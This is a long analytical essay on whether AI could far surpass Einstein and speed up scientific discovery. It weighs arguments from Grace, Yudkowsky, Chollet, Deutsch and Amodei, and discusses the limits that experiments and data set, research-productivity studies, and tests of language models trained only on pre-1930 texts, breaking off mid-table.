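Grace argues that harmful mutations could plausibly produce a wide range of intelligence on their own, so observing a wide range is weak evidence about anything else. She doesn't claim to know how much of the variation they cause. Other causes would support different conclusions. For example, AI Impacts points out that if people were much smarter when their brains spent more energy on thinking, that would suggest that larger machines would be much smarter too.

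A reader asked Grace whether computers might also become better copies of a design that engineers already have. She replied that it would be strange to have a good design and only broken copies of it. Language models have since made that situation less strange. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Alexander attributes the success of OpenAI's models mainly to more computing power and training data, with little hand-built expertise about language. The early models were in a sense poor copies of a design that worked much better at a larger scale.

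### Room above the best human

The argument that intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's starts from the limits of human brains. Evolution did not shape them for science, and they have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Developers can make a machine larger and faster, and copy it along with everything it has learned.

Grace roughly estimated how much brain size alone might add to intelligence. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, and its standard deviation is about 10 percent. A brain of twice the average size would therefore be about seven standard deviations above the mean, and its owner perhaps two standard deviations more intelligent than average. Grace puts this gain at around 300 Elo points, compared with the 30 to 60 that a chess program gains from doubled hardware. At that rate, five doublings of brain size would raise a player's rating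 from 1,300 to 2,800.

She calls the correlations behind this estimate problematic but suggestive. Alexander puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.2, which would reduce the gain to about 180 points. Both figures also depend on a relation among normal brains holding for a brain twice the normal size.

Games give more direct evidence, and they show that the room for improvement beyond the best humans varies by game. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player in May 2017. By October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a difference of about 360 Elo points, so there was plenty of room to improve on the best human. In draughts, programs passed the best humans around 1994, and in 2007 researchers solved the game, meaning they worked out perfect play, which no player can improve on, however intelligent.

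Science could be more like Go, where AI had a lot of room to improve on the best humans, or more like draughts, where it had little. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human expertise and concludes that AI could substantially improve on people in mental simulation and pattern recognition, despite real limits on what anyone can predict. It suggests that AI might master fields that are now too hard for humans. *why do people think intelligence will be easy* argues instead that the returns to more thinking fall steeply just past the best humans, but it relies mostly on intuition and thought experiments.

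The post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024), from the online forum LessWrong, cites Einstein as evidence that small differences between minds can produce large differences in achievement. His brain was much like those of other physicists, and he didn't need three times as much training as they did, yet he achieved far more. The post infers that small changes to an AI near his level might also bring large gains, even if the AI never improves its own design. It therefore advises developers to stop and audit a system whose performance rises unusually fast during training.

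One of the post's examples is Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. Robert Millikan's experiments confirmed the predictions Einstein made from this idea, but Millikan still rejected it. The post presents this as a sign of how far ahead Einstein's intelligence put him. It could just as well be a sign that he was unusually willing to give up an accepted theory, as he was with the ether. A commenter similarly credits Einstein's creativity more than his raw brainpower.

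Other commenters question the inference to AI. One objects, in line with the difficulty model, that a slight lead over everyone else is enough to explain Einstein's output. Another suggests that evolution never tuned human brains for abstract physics, so a chance variation in one person could bring a large gain. Developers already tune AI systems for abstract reasoning, so a small change might improve them much less. Given these objections, I think Einstein's career gives little reason to expect a sudden jump in AI ability at his level. Watching for one during training is still sensible, because it takes little effort and the case for it doesn't depend on the analogy.

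### Chimpanzees and culture

Einstein differed from other physicists in degree. People who expect a far more capable AI to do something different in kind usually cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have built particle accelerators, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. They argue that if tripling brain size made that difference, tripling it again might make another as large.

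The economist Robin Hanson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attribute much of the gap to culture, the knowledge that people accumulate and pass on. Henrich gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a plant that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. Burke and Wills had human brains and plenty of motivation, but they lacked the method for preparing it that generations of people had worked out.

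Human bodies also changed to depend on culture. *Limits to Learning* describes how cooking made powerful jaws and long digestive systems less necessary, while longer childhoods gave people more time to learn from their elders. There is similar evidence from experiments on small children, who differ from chimpanzees most in how readily they copy other people, and less in general skill at solving problems.

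On this view, the larger brain led to physics indirectly. It let humans learn a great deal from others, and physics came after thousands of generations had added to the knowledge they inherited. This is a good argument against the idea that tripling brain size again would have as large an effect. An AI that learns from human writing already has this inherited knowledge, but so do physicists, so a more capable AI would not gain the same advantage over them that humans gained over chimpanzees.

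Culture can't explain the whole gap, however. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes, and the bonobo Kanzi grew up surrounded by human language, but none of these apes learned algebra. A brain has to be able to absorb a culture, and a modest biological change seems to have made that possible. Nobody knows whether another modest change could have a comparable effect.

AI might also pass on culture better than people do. A physicist spends twenty years learning what earlier physicists knew, and most of that physicist's knowledge is lost at death. By contrast, a copy of a program starts with everything the original had learned. Alexander describes the invention of writing as an earlier intelligence explosion because it made people more capable without changing their brains. If Hanson and Henrich are right about how much culture matters, easy and exact copying could matter more than a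 better design.

### Whether people can explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch objects to the chimpanzee comparison for another reason. He holds that any mind able to create explanations can in principle explain anything that has an explanation, so no machine could exceed us in the way we exceed chimpanzees.

Deutsch starts from the fact that any computer above a fairly low threshold can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. A supercomputer is faster than a laptop and has more memory, but there is no kind of calculation that only the supercomputer can do. Deutsch thinks that people have crossed a similar threshold for explanations and that chimpanzees have not. In his view there is no higher threshold, so no further step like the one from chimpanzee to human is possible.

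If he is right, a more capable AI might make discoveries earlier than humans would, or make ones humans have not reached, but humans could in principle understand all of them. The unreached ones could still be very far away. A person who carried out one step of a calculation every second would need about 32,000 years for a trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. At that rate, no one could finish checking a proof of that length, even if they could understand each step.

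Deutsch's claim also goes further than the fact about computers. Someone could carry out a chess program's calculations by hand and choose the right move without knowing why it was good. Deutsch could reply that this person might then look for a shorter explanation, as scientists do when they replace long tables of observations with a law. But we don't know that a short explanation always exists. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, and writing the rest down may not help them see how a hundred parts fit together.

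People who think intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's can accept most of Deutsch's argument. They expect AI to make discoveries sooner than humans would, and to make some that humans would never reach, and greater speed and memory are enough for both. But if Deutsch is right, they can't also claim that humans would be like chimpanzees next to such an AI, unable to understand its science even with patient teaching.

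### One scale for people and machines

Step 4 requires a scale that can place an AI far above Einstein. In chess, Elo ratings can place programs far above the best human players, since the same games test both. Science has no such scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that there can't be a single correct scale for intelligence in general.

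Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others. Measuring intelligence with one number requires deciding how to divide them up and how much each should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such choice is arbitrary, because an equally reasonable one could give a very different result.

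Who ranks higher can depend on the weights. Suppose a program scores 10 at algebra and 2 at choosing problems, while a physicist scores 6 at each. With equal weights, they tie at 6. The program leads by 7.3 to 6 if algebra counts for two thirds of the total, and trails by 4.7 to 6 if choosing problems does.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would show, sometimes within the same field. An image classifier, for instance, can identify objects under a huge range of conditions but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that a ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it, and that a high score on one type of task doesn't prove broad ability.

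Alexander defends the ordinary concept of intelligence by comparing it to strength. Strength is not a single thing, but the various abilities we mean by the word tend to be correlated, so we can still say that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. Mental abilities are correlated too. Verbal and mathematical SAT scores have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on both parts of the SAT.

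This is a good defence of rough comparisons, and Alexander doesn't claim more than that. It works best when one side is ahead on nearly everything. If an AI were better than Einstein at every part of physics, we could call it a better physicist without deciding how much each part matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely, even in very capable systems, because machines and brains work so differently.

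The correlations Alexander cites are also among people or among successive language models, so they don't show how a model's abilities go together compared with a person's. Alexander suggested in a 2017 essay that an AI can seem to stay in the human range for years because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars, for example, had faster reflexes than any driver but had trouble with ice on the road.

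If the scale is only meant to predict scientific discovery, it should weight the abilities it measures in whatever way predicts discovery best. Shockley's hurdles suggest that a simple average would be wrong, since one very weak ability can cancel the gains from several strong ones. Nobody has worked out the weights for machines, and the weights for people may not apply to them.

### What a perfect Olympiad score predicts

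In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 two systems scored 100 percent on Olympiad problems, according to their companies.

A teenager with the maximum of 42 points would be 26 points above the average contestant in Agarwal and Gaule's data. Their estimates imply that this teenager has a 48 percent chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, compared with 22 percent for the average contestant, and can be expected to publish about twice as much and receive about three times as many citations. The same score alone would not be a good reason to expect any of this from a program.

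The estimates work for teenagers because a high score usually comes with other qualities. Someone who can solve all six problems at 17 has learned a lot of mathematics quickly from a limited number of books and exercises, probably enjoys it, and can go on learning for decades. Many such people also become good at finding questions worth asking, which the Olympiad doesn't test because the organisers supply the problems. A program can train on far more problems than any teenager could read. It may reach the same score without these other qualities, or with much more of some of them.

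Even among people, success at one demanding task does not always predict success at others. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That is a high score, but about 80 million people would match or exceed it.

A perfect score is still direct evidence that a system can find difficult proofs, which is a large part of mathematics. Finding out what else the system can do requires giving it research problems and seeing what it discovers.

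### How the "village idiot" chart has fared

Language models have let people check Yudkowsky's chart, which places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. In 2025, a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that AI had spent less than 7 percent of its 75-year history, or about five years, between those two levels, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He also said that he had won a bet against his peers on this question.

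His reply started a dispute on LessWrong about what the chart had claimed. Some readers thought it claimed that there was an enormous space above Einstein, which language models can't have disproved because they haven't reached that level. The dispute is hard to settle because the chart has no labelled axes. Yudkowsky explained that he was conceding a point about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

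Critics replied that people in his circle had once expected AI to go from almost no intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Bostrom predicted similarly fast progress in his 2015 talk. One reader had placed GPT-2 at roughly the level of a chimpanzee and GPT-4 slightly above the village idiot, and calculated that AI should have reached Einstein's level within about a year after that.

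Defenders of the chart blame language models' slow progress through the human range on the way developers build them. A model learns by imitating human text, so it quickly becomes about as good as the people who wrote the text. To improve further, it needs better data or new training methods, which researchers have to develop step by step. Others think that models make up for weak reasoning with an enormous amount of knowledge, and that adding knowledge raises performance only slowly. Under either explanation, an AI of a different design might still cross the human range quickly.

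That may be true, but it makes the chart very hard to test, because its defenders can say that any AI that improves slowly has the wrong design. Others doubt that progress slowed at all at the human level, since measured performance has kept rising fairly smoothly as developers have used more computing power.

I think the critics are right about timing. Crossing the human range has taken AI years, and anyone who planned for it to take days would have been badly wrong, although five years is still short compared with the decades it took in chess. The dispute provides no evidence about how far intelligence can go beyond Einstein's, because both sides were arguing about the range below him.

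AI's strange mix of abilities also makes the timing less definite than either side assumes. In 2023, GPT-4 knew more facts than Einstein but still made counting mistakes that a child would notice. It was better than both the village idiot and Einstein in some respects and worse than both in others, so there was no particular day when AI reached the village idiot's level and started towards Einstein's.

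## What a discovery needs besides intelligence

Step 5 of the argument, that thinking can reach some of the remaining breakthroughs, would be easiest to defend if a good enough thinker needed hardly any data. Yudkowsky claims almost exactly this in *That Alien Message* (2008). He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, and might even guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

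Yudkowsky uses a short story to argue that people normally extract only a tiny part of what their observations could tell them. In the story, the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one every second, and people record each change as a 1 or a 0. After about seven weeks they have a picture of some four million bits, apparently from another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then, physicists have worked out much of how objects in the other universe move.

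Yet new data matter a great deal even in the story. After ten years of work, most of the world's best minds still have two rival theories of the first picture. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out one of them.

### How many bits single out a theory

Yudkowsky explains the reasoning behind the claim in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Suppose eight theories of gravity are equally likely, and each yes-or-no test rules out half of those that remain. The first test leaves four theories, the second leaves two and the third leaves one. Three bits are enough because 2³ = 8. Picking one theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. With only 20 bits, about a hundred theories would still fit.

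A theory that starts with a 1 in 100 million chance of being right has a 57 percent chance after 27 bits of evidence in its favour, and over 99 percent after 34 bits. Most of the evidence therefore goes into finding the theory, and a little more makes it nearly certain.

Yudkowsky uses this to defend Einstein, who said he would have felt sorry for God if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must already have had a lot of evidence to pick out the right equations at all. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to notice the theory and too little to be confident in it.

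Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that most theorists who feel sure of a theory are wrong, so Einstein may have reasoned as they did and been lucky. Luck can replace evidence in this calculation. If 128 physicists each follow a different hunch and one is right, that physicist has gained seven bits without observing anything. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that there are too many possible theories for pure chance to explain Einstein's success, and that Einstein succeeded several times in a row. This is a good argument against pure chance, but luck may still have supplied some of the bits. Einstein's record also includes thirty years of failed hunches about a unified theory.

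The rest of the bits came from other people's earlier physics. Yudkowsky says Einstein studied the known laws, worked out what they had in common, and used that to predict the next one. The new theory had to conserve energy and momentum, agree with special relativity, and explain why all bodies fall at the same rate. Each requirement ruled out a huge number of equations. But those requirements summarised centuries of experiments, so Einstein's example shows that a person can do a lot with existing data, which is a much weaker claim than the one about the apple.

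Yudkowsky also writes that Einstein completed his whole chain of reasoning without making a mistake that took further experiments to correct. That is true only in a narrow sense, since Einstein defended a wrong theory for more than two years before he found the right one. Yudkowsky himself warns that people remember those who guessed correctly from the least evidence and forget most of those who tried the same and failed.

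One figure in *Einstein's Speed* counts against the argument from the intelligence gap. Yudkowsky guesses that a world-class genius needs no more than one-in-a-million ability, which implies at least six thousand potential Einsteins alive today. Physics has not had that many Einsteins, so if his guess is even roughly right, something other than raw ability must be scarce, whether that is training, a good choice of problem, or data.

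### Many theories, the same observations

The calculation with bits assumes that the theories predict different observations. If all eight theories of gravity predict that apples fall, then watching a thousand apples fall rules out none of them. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence does not determine which theory is true.

For example, suppose an apple has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units in three successive frames, at times *t* = 0, 1 and 2. The distance *t*² fits perfectly. So does

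*t*² + *k* × *t*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)

for any value of *k*, because the extra term is zero in all three frames. If *k* is 0, the apple will have fallen 9 units by the fourth frame, and if *k* is 1 it will have fallen 15. No amount of thought about the first three frames can prove which is right. A thinker can only prefer the simpler formula, which here means setting *k* to 0.

However, a preference for simplicity does not lead from the apple to general relativity, as a physicist who blogs as titotal argued in 2023 (*could a superintelligence deduce*). The simplest theory of a falling apple is that things accelerate downwards. Even Newton's theory is more complicated, because it requires an unseen object more than 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The video also can't show whether there is a planet underneath, because by Einstein's equivalence principle the apple would fall the same way in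 an accelerating spaceship.

More frames would not help much, because nearly everything in them would be irrelevant or repeat earlier ones. Two apples attract each other, but at half a metre apart the force is only a few trillionths of a newton. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed an experiment designed for the purpose, with 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance, and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

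Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that a short computer program can express general relativity, while a single webcam image contains millions of bits. That is a reasonable argument that a mind with enormous computing power would have the theory on a list of simple possibilities. Yudkowsky says only that the mind would be considering it, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. But the list would also contain a vast number of other theories that fit the images of the apple equally well. To use general relativity, the mind would have to know that it was the right theory, and for that it would need observations about which the theories make different predictions.

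### When more intelligence stops helping

A more useful question is how much more a project would achieve with more intelligence if everything else stayed the same. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this the *marginal returns to intelligence* in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask the same question about labour and land. An air force with more planes than pilots benefits from another pilot, but once every plane has one, another pilot adds very little.

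Scientific progress is often limited by a lack of data. According to Amodei, particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He says it isn't clear that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. For example, theorists proposed the particle called the Higgs boson in 1964, but experimenters didn't confirm it until 2012, using an accelerator 27 kilometres around.

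Experiments also take time. Cells grow at their own speed, animal studies can take months, and studies of people often take years. Many experiments have to happen in sequence because each one depends on the result of the last. Laws and ethics add further delays, which are justified when an experiment could injure people.

Some systems are hard to predict no matter how much anyone knows about them. If small errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Physical laws also set limits, such as the speed of light, that no discovery is likely to remove.

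Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these obstacles in time. For example, a clever biologist may find a way to do an experiment in a dish that used to require live animals. Better drugs can also be tested in smaller trials. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need many patients to tell its effect from chance. As a rule, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works ten times as well can be tested on about a hundredth as many.

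### How much experiments limit the pace

Suppose a research project takes two years, one for thinking and one for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast but can't shorten the experiments would finish in 1.1 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the year of experiments, so faster thinking alone can at most double the pace. If the AI also designed better experiments that took a tenth of the time, the project could take as little as a tenth of a year, making it up to 20 times as fast.

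More generally, if experiments take up a share *e* of a project's time, thinking becomes *s* times as fast, and experiments shrink to a fraction *d* of their former length, the project becomes

1 / (*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*)/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The table applies it to three fields. The shares are rough guesses for illustration, and "waiting" includes time spent on long computations as well as experiments.

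| Field | Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Unlimited thinking speed | Unlimited speed, and waiting cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1% | 9 times the pace | 100 | 1,000 |
| Theoretical physics | 20% | 3.6 | 5 | 50 |
| Biology | 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

Mathematics gains the most from faster thinking because a proof needs no measurements. By these figures, faster thinking alone adds almost nothing in biology, where nearly all the gain comes from better experiments. The figure for theoretical physics is an average of very different cases. Einstein spent most of 1912 to 1915 thinking about data he already had, whereas the theorists who proposed the Higgs boson had to wait for an accelerator to test their prediction.

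The calculation also shows that a faster mind would spend less time thinking but would still need better ideas to spend less time waiting for experiments. Anyone who expects an AI to transform biology therefore has to expect it to be good at designing experiments, and its speed is not evidence that it will be.

Amodei predicts that AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. If 80 percent of the time in a biology project is waiting, making each project ten times faster would require cutting the waiting to an eighth, even if the thinking took no time. Running more projects at once could also produce more discoveries a year without speeding up any one of them, but that would take more laboratories as well as more thinking. Amodei doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because too many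 experiments would have to succeed the first time.

His main evidence is that a few researchers make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. The first point suggests skill, but it may also reflect the extra money and better colleagues that famous scientists get. His example of the second is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that uses part of the immune system of bacteria. He says biologists had known about this part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

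Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in 1987, but did not know what they were for. In 2005, three groups searched databases and found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. An experiment in 2007 showed that the system protects bacteria against viruses, and in 2012 biochemists showed that they could make it cut DNA at a place they chose. A better thinker might have found the match as soon as the databases contained the right viruses, but the later steps needed laboratory work. CRISPR is decent evidence that more intelligence would have helped, but it doesn't show that intelligence would have saved anything like 25 years.

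Amodei heads a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in high expectations, but some readers think his are too low. A commenter in *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that he seems to assume AIs will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei answers, in a footnote quoted in the discussion, that AI will probably help build better AI, but that falling marginal returns will make the effect smaller than people imagine. The dispute is over whether returns will fall that quickly.

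### Discovery as the work of a civilisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher, is more sceptical about what a single mind can do. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had a brain like ours but could not read, and discovered no physics. He adds that people with extremely high IQs mostly don't solve the great outstanding problems, as he would expect them to if brains were what mattered. He concludes that only civilisation as a whole can build a superhuman AI, and that such an AI could not build a better one alone. The record of multiple discoveries supports part of this argument, since it suggests that discoveries depend heavily on shared knowledge and tools.

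Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many centuries. A single system can therefore outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation, at least in one field.

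Go is an unusually favourable field, however. AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules, so it could simulate millions of games and determine with certainty who had won each one. It spent no time waiting for experiments. Physicists and biologists don't have the complete rules of nature and can't simulate what they don't yet know. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence about mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but much weaker evidence about biology.

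Chollet overstates his case when he claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast while their computers stayed the same. He expects that progress would be much faster, even if only fifty times as fast. By the formula above, a fiftyfold gain would mean that researchers spend about 2 percent of their time waiting for computers. That seems too low for a field in which training a large model can take months. But even if the share were 50 percent, the pace of progress would double, so thinking would still be a bottleneck.

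Chollet's other argument is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he applies this argument to science, where resources have grown exponentially while progress, in his view, has been only linear. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky cites the world economy's exponential growth as proof that people often get around bottlenecks. He largely agrees with Chollet about the recent pace of science but blames bureaucracy. Settling the matter requires a way to measure progress, which economists have since tried to provide.

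### Are breakthroughs getting harder to find?

Some breakthroughs almost certainly remain. General relativity and quantum mechanics give conflicting accounts of what happens inside a black hole, so at least one of them is incomplete, and physicists do not know what most of the matter in the universe is made of. It is less certain that thinking alone can find the answers. Testing quantum gravity directly might require an accelerator with about a quadrillion times the energy of today's largest.

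The best-known evidence that research is getting harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They defined research productivity as the growth that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace, they found, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity fell in farming and medicine. For the American economy, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

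However, the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period, a two-millionfold increase, so each researcher at the end of the period added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in the early 1970s did. Counting doublings makes sense for studying economic growth, but it doesn't measure discovery, and a better chip seldom involves a breakthrough in this report's sense.

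In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that research might get harder because each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. Inventors respond by starting later, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In separate work, he found that the age at which people did Nobel-winning research or made great inventions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

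These findings can be read as evidence either against or for the argument from the intelligence gap. If every advance takes more effort than the last, a more capable AI will soon run into the same difficulty. But the findings describe a shortage of researchers, which AI could relieve. The number of human researchers cannot double every 13 years forever, whereas a company can run as many copies of a program as its computers allow. Chollet says that the burden of knowledge, the growing time that researchers spend on training, slows science, while Yudkowsky regards it as a defect of human brains that a machine need not share.

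A rough calculation with the chip data illustrates both readings. If 21 doublings raised the required effort 18-fold, each doubling needed about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by a thousand, progress would at first be a thousand times as fast, and it would take about fifty more doublings to slow to the old pace. That gain would be enormous, but long before the fiftieth doubling, each transistor on a flat chip would have to be smaller than an atom, so the number of researchers would no longer be what limited progress.

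How much AI could help depends on why research has become harder. If the main cause is the burden of knowledge, AI could remove much of that burden. If researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI would help as long as the remaining ones need only more thought. If they need larger and more expensive instruments, more thought would help only by making those instruments cheaper or unnecessary. Bloom and colleagues measured the combined effect of all these causes and did not separate them.

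### Can thinking replace experiments?

In a 2025 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks and examines how the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the total gain. A similar idea underlies the two-year project and Shockley's observation that one weak factor can hold back a researcher who is strong in all the others.

Economists have a standard formula for cases like this. If *I* is the amount of intelligence a field uses and *P* is the amount of physical work, such as experiments, then its output is

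(½*I*ʳ + ½*P*ʳ)^(1/*r*),

where *r* describes how easily one can replace the other. Suppose *I* and *P* both start at 1, so output is also 1. If *r* is −1, a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises output to 1.98, and no further increase can raise it above 2. If *r* is ½, the same increase raises output to about 30, and there is no upper limit.

The large disagreement between people like Chollet and people like Yudkowsky could therefore come from different assumptions about a single number, *r*. Nobody has measured *r* for science, and it probably differs between fields and changes over time. When Einstein had the equivalence principle but no field equations, he needed more thought, whereas a particle physicist with a hundred theories needs data to choose between them. It may also be possible to change *r*. With an accurate enough simulation of a cell, biologists could replace many experiments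 with computation, but they would first need a great many experiments to build and check it.

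## Tests on models trained only on older texts

Developers can train a language model only on texts from before a chosen date. If such a *historical model* made a discovery that people made only after that date, it could not have copied the answer. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed this as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026), a post on a business blog, takes a pass to mean that AGI has arrived, which is a very high bar because almost every human would fail.

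A 1911 cut-off gives the system a head start, because by then Einstein had published the equivalence principle and predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. He still had to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime and find the field equations. With a 1906 cut-off, the system would also have to come up with the equivalence principle, the idea that started Einstein's work on general relativity.

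A fuller design for the Einstein test appeared in May 2026. Developers submit their system to a testing team, and an expert committee then picks a past breakthrough and collects what people knew before it. The testing team tells the system which problems scientists of the time couldn't solve. Other experts act as its research assistants and supply the results of any experiment it requests that was possible at the time. If the experiment was impossible, the system can design a different one, which the experts must have carried out. The run ends when the system claims success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, it must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

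The assistants are a good addition because many breakthroughs depended on someone thinking to make a particular measurement. The tests tried so far have been much simpler.

### GPT-1900, Talkie-1930 and the 1913 model

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to what Hassabis proposed. It has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers.

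According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the prompts present observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot bodies, and radioactive decay. The model has to reason about why its physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher.

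Explaining why a theory fails is the easier part of discovery. Lorentz understood the problems with the ether theory as well as anyone and still didn't give it up. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-1900 found a new principle.

The cut-off is also looser than the model's name suggests. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training text includes some from after 1900, and Hla trained a stricter version without it. The card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the version on which he built the physics models, lists extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Those few years matter because Max Planck introduced packets of energy in December 1900, and Lorentz published essentially the exact equations of special relativity, in English, in 1904. A model that had read about either would have much less left to discover. Hla's sister model *GPT-1905*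 was trained on about 40 billion tokens, and its card lists Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory among the material it covers.

Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as a conversation partner from the past and a tool for studying how language models generalise. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, including the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936.

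Researchers have tested whether models like Talkie can write programs in Python, a language from 1991. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 tries at every new problem. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best answer, the example encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. No text from 1930 contains that answer, so the model did generalise, though it only had to change one character.

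The third model is TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built it mainly for historians, social scientists and language model researchers. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Luo and colleagues name the Einstein test as one use that would require a model with no knowledge from after its cutoff, and they put a lot of work into checking how close TypewriterLM comes to that standard.

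### Measuring what slipped in

One way to look for leaked knowledge is to measure the probability a language model assigns to a description of an event. If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the description carries 100 bits of surprise, or one bit per byte. The surprise should be higher for a model that has never been trained on text about the event.

Levine and colleagues measured a model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia and found that surprise rose around each historical model's cut-off, but not for a modern model. These results are averages, though, and an average can still rise after the cut-off even if the model has read about a few of the later events.

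Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The table shows how often each model gave both the right year and correct further information. The figures in brackets show how often the further information was correct, whatever year the model gave.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
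| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
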